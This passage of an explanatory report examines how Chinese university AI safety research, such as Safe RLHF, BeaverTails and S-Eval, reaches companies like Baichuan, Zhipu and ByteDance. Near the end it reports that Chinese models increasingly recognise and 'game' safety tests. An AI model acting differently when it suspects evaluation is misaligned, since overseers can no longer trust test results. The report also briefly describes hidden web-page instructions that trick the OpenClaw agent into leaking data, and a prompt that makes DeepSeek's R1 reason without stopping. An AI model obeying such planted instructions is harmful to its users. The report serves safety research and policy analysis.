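3. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.
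4. The chatbot learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit.

In symbols, the last step is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ −d,

where E is the average over many questions and answers, and d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. The training algorithm turns the limit into a penalty, λ, and has the chatbot maximise

E[R] − λ × (E[C] + d).

If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers become less attractive. If it is below the limit, λ falls.

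For example, suppose a chatbot can answer a risky question in three ways, and d is zero:

| Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 4 |
| Careful | 6 | −1 |
| Refusal | 1 | −3 |

When λ is 0.5, a full answer is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and a careful one is worth 6.5. The chatbot gives more full answers, the average cost rises above zero, and λ rises. When λ is 1, the full answer is worth 6 and the careful one 7, so the chatbot becomes more careful and λ falls. The two are equal when λ is 0.8. The chatbot does best by giving the full answer 20% of the time and the careful one 80%, for an average cost of zero and an average reward of 6.8. It never refuses, because a refusal gives up too much reward.

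The example also shows a weakness. The limit applies only to the average, so four careful answers offset one dangerous one, and one answer in five is still harmful. Dai and colleagues started from a stricter rule that every answer be safe, but they relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. The margin d partly fixes this. If d is 1, the best choice in the example is to give the careful answer every time, and the average reward falls only from 6.8 to 6.

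Dai and colleagues tried the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Human annotators judged which answers were harmful, so the result avoids the automatic grader errors that affect many safety papers. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, and none worked as well as letting the penalty adjust.

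The test also had limits. The team wrote many of the questions itself and took others from the same red-teaming sessions that supplied its training questions. The test covered only single exchanges, and the team described the financial cost of the work as substantial.

Dai and colleagues presented the paper as a spotlight at ICLR 2024, and other researchers are still building on it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on average cost with stronger guarantees, and a third, SafeDPO, that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It also proposes a method that leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model writes its answer.

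### What reached Baichuan

Baichuan had access to the Safe RLHF method and to researchers who had worked on it. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes two chatbots that the company released in September 2023. Seven of the report's 55 authors were from Peking University, including Yang Yaodong, and six of those seven also wrote *Safe RLHF*. One of the six, Ji Jiaming, has described being a core member of the team that did Baichuan's RLHF. The code for Safe RLHF had been public since May, and *BeaverTails* (2023) had described a trial of the method in July.

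But the Baichuan 2 report describes ordinary RLHF, with a single reward model that combines helpfulness and harmlessness. It mentions no separate cost model and no limit on average cost. The company may have tried Safe RLHF and left it out of the report, since technical reports are seldom complete. Still, Safe RLHF would have needed at least five models running together during this training, and the report lists four: the chatbot, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a "critic" that estimates how well an unfinished answer will score.

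Baichuan did use a different university method, DPO, to train for safety. Researchers at Stanford had published it about four months earlier. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. According to Yang and colleagues, it let them fix particular weaknesses with little labelled data. A company can therefore adopt academic work very quickly if the method is simple and inexpensive.

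Peking University's work had a clearer influence on how Baichuan tested its models. Inspired by BeaverTails, the company had annotators write 1,400 risky prompts, then expanded these to 70,000, spread evenly over seven categories. The larger Baichuan 2 chatbot scored 97.5% on average, against 93.6% for Vicuna-13B, a foreign model of the same size. Nearly all of that lead came from one category, "sensitive topics", where Baichuan scored 87% and Vicuna 61%. In the other six, both averaged about 99%. In China sensitive topics usually include politics, so the test separated the two models mainly in the category a Chinese company most needed to check before seeking a regulator's approval.

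The following year, *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) no longer shared any authors with *Safe RLHF*, though five of its authors were from Peking University. Baichuan again trained with one reward and no cost limit. It compared PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it had used before, with GRPO, a newer one from DeepSeek that doesn't use a critic model. Baichuan chose GRPO because it performed about as well and needed little more than half the resources. Baichuan was unlikely to add a model for safety when it had just removed one to save money.

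Lin and colleagues also use "alignment" in a sense that has little to do with preventing harm. Their chapter on key abilities covers instruction following, mathematics, reasoning, code and tool use, and they devote no chapter or section to safety.

The documented transfers are skilled people and an idea for a test. This only partly supports the claim that academic rewards favour methods companies can't use. Safe RLHF is a training method for a problem that every chatbot company has, and its inventors released their code and data. They were working with a company when they wrote the paper, and a leading conference rewarded the paper. Academic incentives didn't stop them from building something practical, but gave them little reason to spend another year making it cheap enough for Baichuan.

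### Work that companies and universities did together

A company that helps make a safety tool presumably wants one. A recent example came after OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf, spread quickly through China in early 2026. By mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team was warning that hidden instructions in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. Researchers from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, a financial technology company, published a five-layer security framework covering the agent's whole life cycle, according to AI Safety in China.

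Ant Group has reason to want secure agents, since an agent with access to someone's payment account could lose their money. But the framework is a way to organise defences, and a company could agree with all five layers without changing any code. There appears to be no public record of whether Ant Group runs it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and CAICT, a government-linked academy, reported a flaw in OpenClaw and contributed a patch for it, which is easier to adopt than a framework.

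S-Eval, the benchmark from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses one language model to write risky test questions and another to judge the answers, so the test can grow as new risks appear. Its developers report that an industrial partner uses it to check several models that serve millions of people. They don't name the partner, and Alibaba staff helped write the paper, so this is less independent than adoption by a company with no part in the work. It is still the best sign in these cases that a company routinely uses a safety test from a Chinese university.

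University researchers also help companies test their models. In August 2026 Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua and is also known as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that people from Tsinghua, Nankai University and several security firms, including a Tencent laboratory, took part in red-teaming the model. They used it to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. This measures how good the model is at finding flaws, which is useful to know before release, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal or whether Zhipu adopted any method the academics had published.

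Companies can use some academic findings without a partnership. According to ChinAI, a Peking University team discovered that asking DeepSeek's R1 for "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make it reason without ever stopping, as could random garbled characters. DeepSeek had good reason to fix this flaw, because someone could use it to waste the company's computing power. If DeepSeek fixed the flaw without announcing it, nobody outside the company would be able to credit the university.

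### What companies say about their own testing

The companies may be responsible for the lack of visible adoption. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm. The count covers 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026.

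| Public safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. That leaves 13 releases with some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The count treats all releases alike. A company that publishes a careful test of its best model and then releases nine smaller versions without publishing tests of them would have a disclosure rate of 10%. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such tests. A count of flagship models since 2024 would measure current practice more fairly.

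Even so, such a low rate severely limits what outsiders can learn about adoption. If companies had tested half of the 857 models on a university benchmark, and were as likely to publish those results as any others, only about 15 releases would show it. Someone who read every technical report would wrongly conclude that companies hardly ever used academic tests.

Secrecy explains part of the gap. Some of the 813 models have certainly been through the content safety tests that chatbots need for approval, but nobody published the results. In July 2025 CAICT released its own evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so a customer choosing between two chatbots would learn little from them.

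There is also evidence of weak demand for university safety benchmarks. DeepSeek did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing its V3.2 model in late 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. If it ran none, it had no use for a better benchmark from a university.

Baichuan's example suggests that companies may also want safety work but prefer to do it themselves. For Baichuan 2, ten specialists with experience in internet security guided 50 contract workers, who produced 200,000 attack prompts. Few university groups could afford that, and common academic test sets have only a few hundred requests. If most large companies do the same, they may take little from universities despite their strong demand for safety.

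Requiring companies to disclose more would help distinguish these explanations. If secrecy is the main reason, the disclosures would show that companies already use a lot of academic work. If demand is weak, they would show little testing of any kind. If the research is unsuitable, they would show a lot of testing with tools that companies had built or bought.

Demand for safety work has grown in 2026. Zhipu said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also delayed releasing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. Chinese academics publish on screening, monitoring and refusal training,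 but Zhipu didn't say in its announcement where its versions came from.

### ByteDance's alignment department

In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, created a safety department within Seed, its AI research unit. The state-backed newspaper The Paper reported that no other leading Chinese AI lab had a separate department for safety and alignment. The department is called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. Its work includes making agents safer and preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

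Seed began by advertising for ten researchers, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Its recruitment post indicates the skills it wanted through five areas of research, which AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) lists:

- safety training at every stage of a model's development;
- automated testing for vulnerabilities;
- tools to monitor and explain what models do;
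- environments for testing AI agents;
- preparation for emerging risks.

Someone who has written jailbreak papers at a Chinese university would be well prepared for the second area and partly prepared for the fourth. The third should suit interpretability researchers such as Fu Jie, who could not get enough company funding for that subject in 2024. Safety training is harder to learn at a university, because a student who has never had the computing power to train a large model can't have practised making one safe at each stage. Seed promised its new team computing resources comparable to those of the teams that build its main models.

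Ten posts are too few to change what thousands of Chinese doctoral students choose to study, and some of the ten may go to people in California. The posts also came too late to explain the rise in safety papers up to April 2026. But ten is a lot for a field in which each main company may have ten or fewer already.

The department may matter more as a user of academic work. Seed said it would work with universities and seek independent testing, so academics could get a partner that knows what it needs and has the staff to try their methods. So far, few state grants for safety research require a company partner.

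### What companies need from a safety method

A company needs a method that is cheap to run. If a filter costs a thousandth of a yuan per request, an academic who tests it on 500 requests spends half a yuan and has no reason to mention the cost. A company with 100 million requests a day would spend 36.5 million yuan a year, or about $5 million. It might prefer a filter that catches slightly fewer attacks at a tenth of the price, but a paper about that filter would report a lower score than papers about rival filters.

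Universities do sometimes work on making training cheaper. SafeDPO makes Safe RLHF simpler to train, and DPO's popularity shows that a paper on a cheaper method can be very successful. Reviewers seem to value lower costs when they come from a new idea.

Wrongful refusals are another cost, and users notice them quickly. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests it would block:

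| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |

More than 90% of the people the filter blocks have done nothing wrong. A paper that tests the filter only on harmful requests would report only the 95%. Companies also need to check helpfulness before release, as Baichuan did when it measured helpfulness before and after safety training and found it largely unchanged. *Safe RLHF* also measured helpfulness, so it met companies' needs on this point.

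Companies also need someone to keep a method working as their models change. The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count each released about 17 models per year on average, or one every three weeks. Many of these were probably small variants, but any of them could break a filter that worked on the previous model. A university group usually moves on after publishing its paper, and its students graduate.

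Tests also become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that in only a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A company that relied on a test from the previous year could mistake this recognition for better behaviour.

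Finally, a company needs results for its own models, and academic data often come from someone else's. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues released 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels in 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The answers came from Llama models, made by the American company Meta. Such data are fine for comparing research methods, but Baichuan had found that answers from other companies' models and public datasets did not make its reward model more accurate. It trained the reward model only on answers from its own models. Even a large, careful and free dataset can therefore be of little use to a company whose chatbot makes different mistakes.

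Chinese academics are well placed to fix this, because many leading Chinese models have open weights. A group at Fudan or Zhejiang University can download one, collect its mistakes and build a dataset around them. But the group can usually start only after the release, when the company may already be training the next model. To be useful earlier, it would need unreleased versions and some record of what users ask, which only the company can provide.
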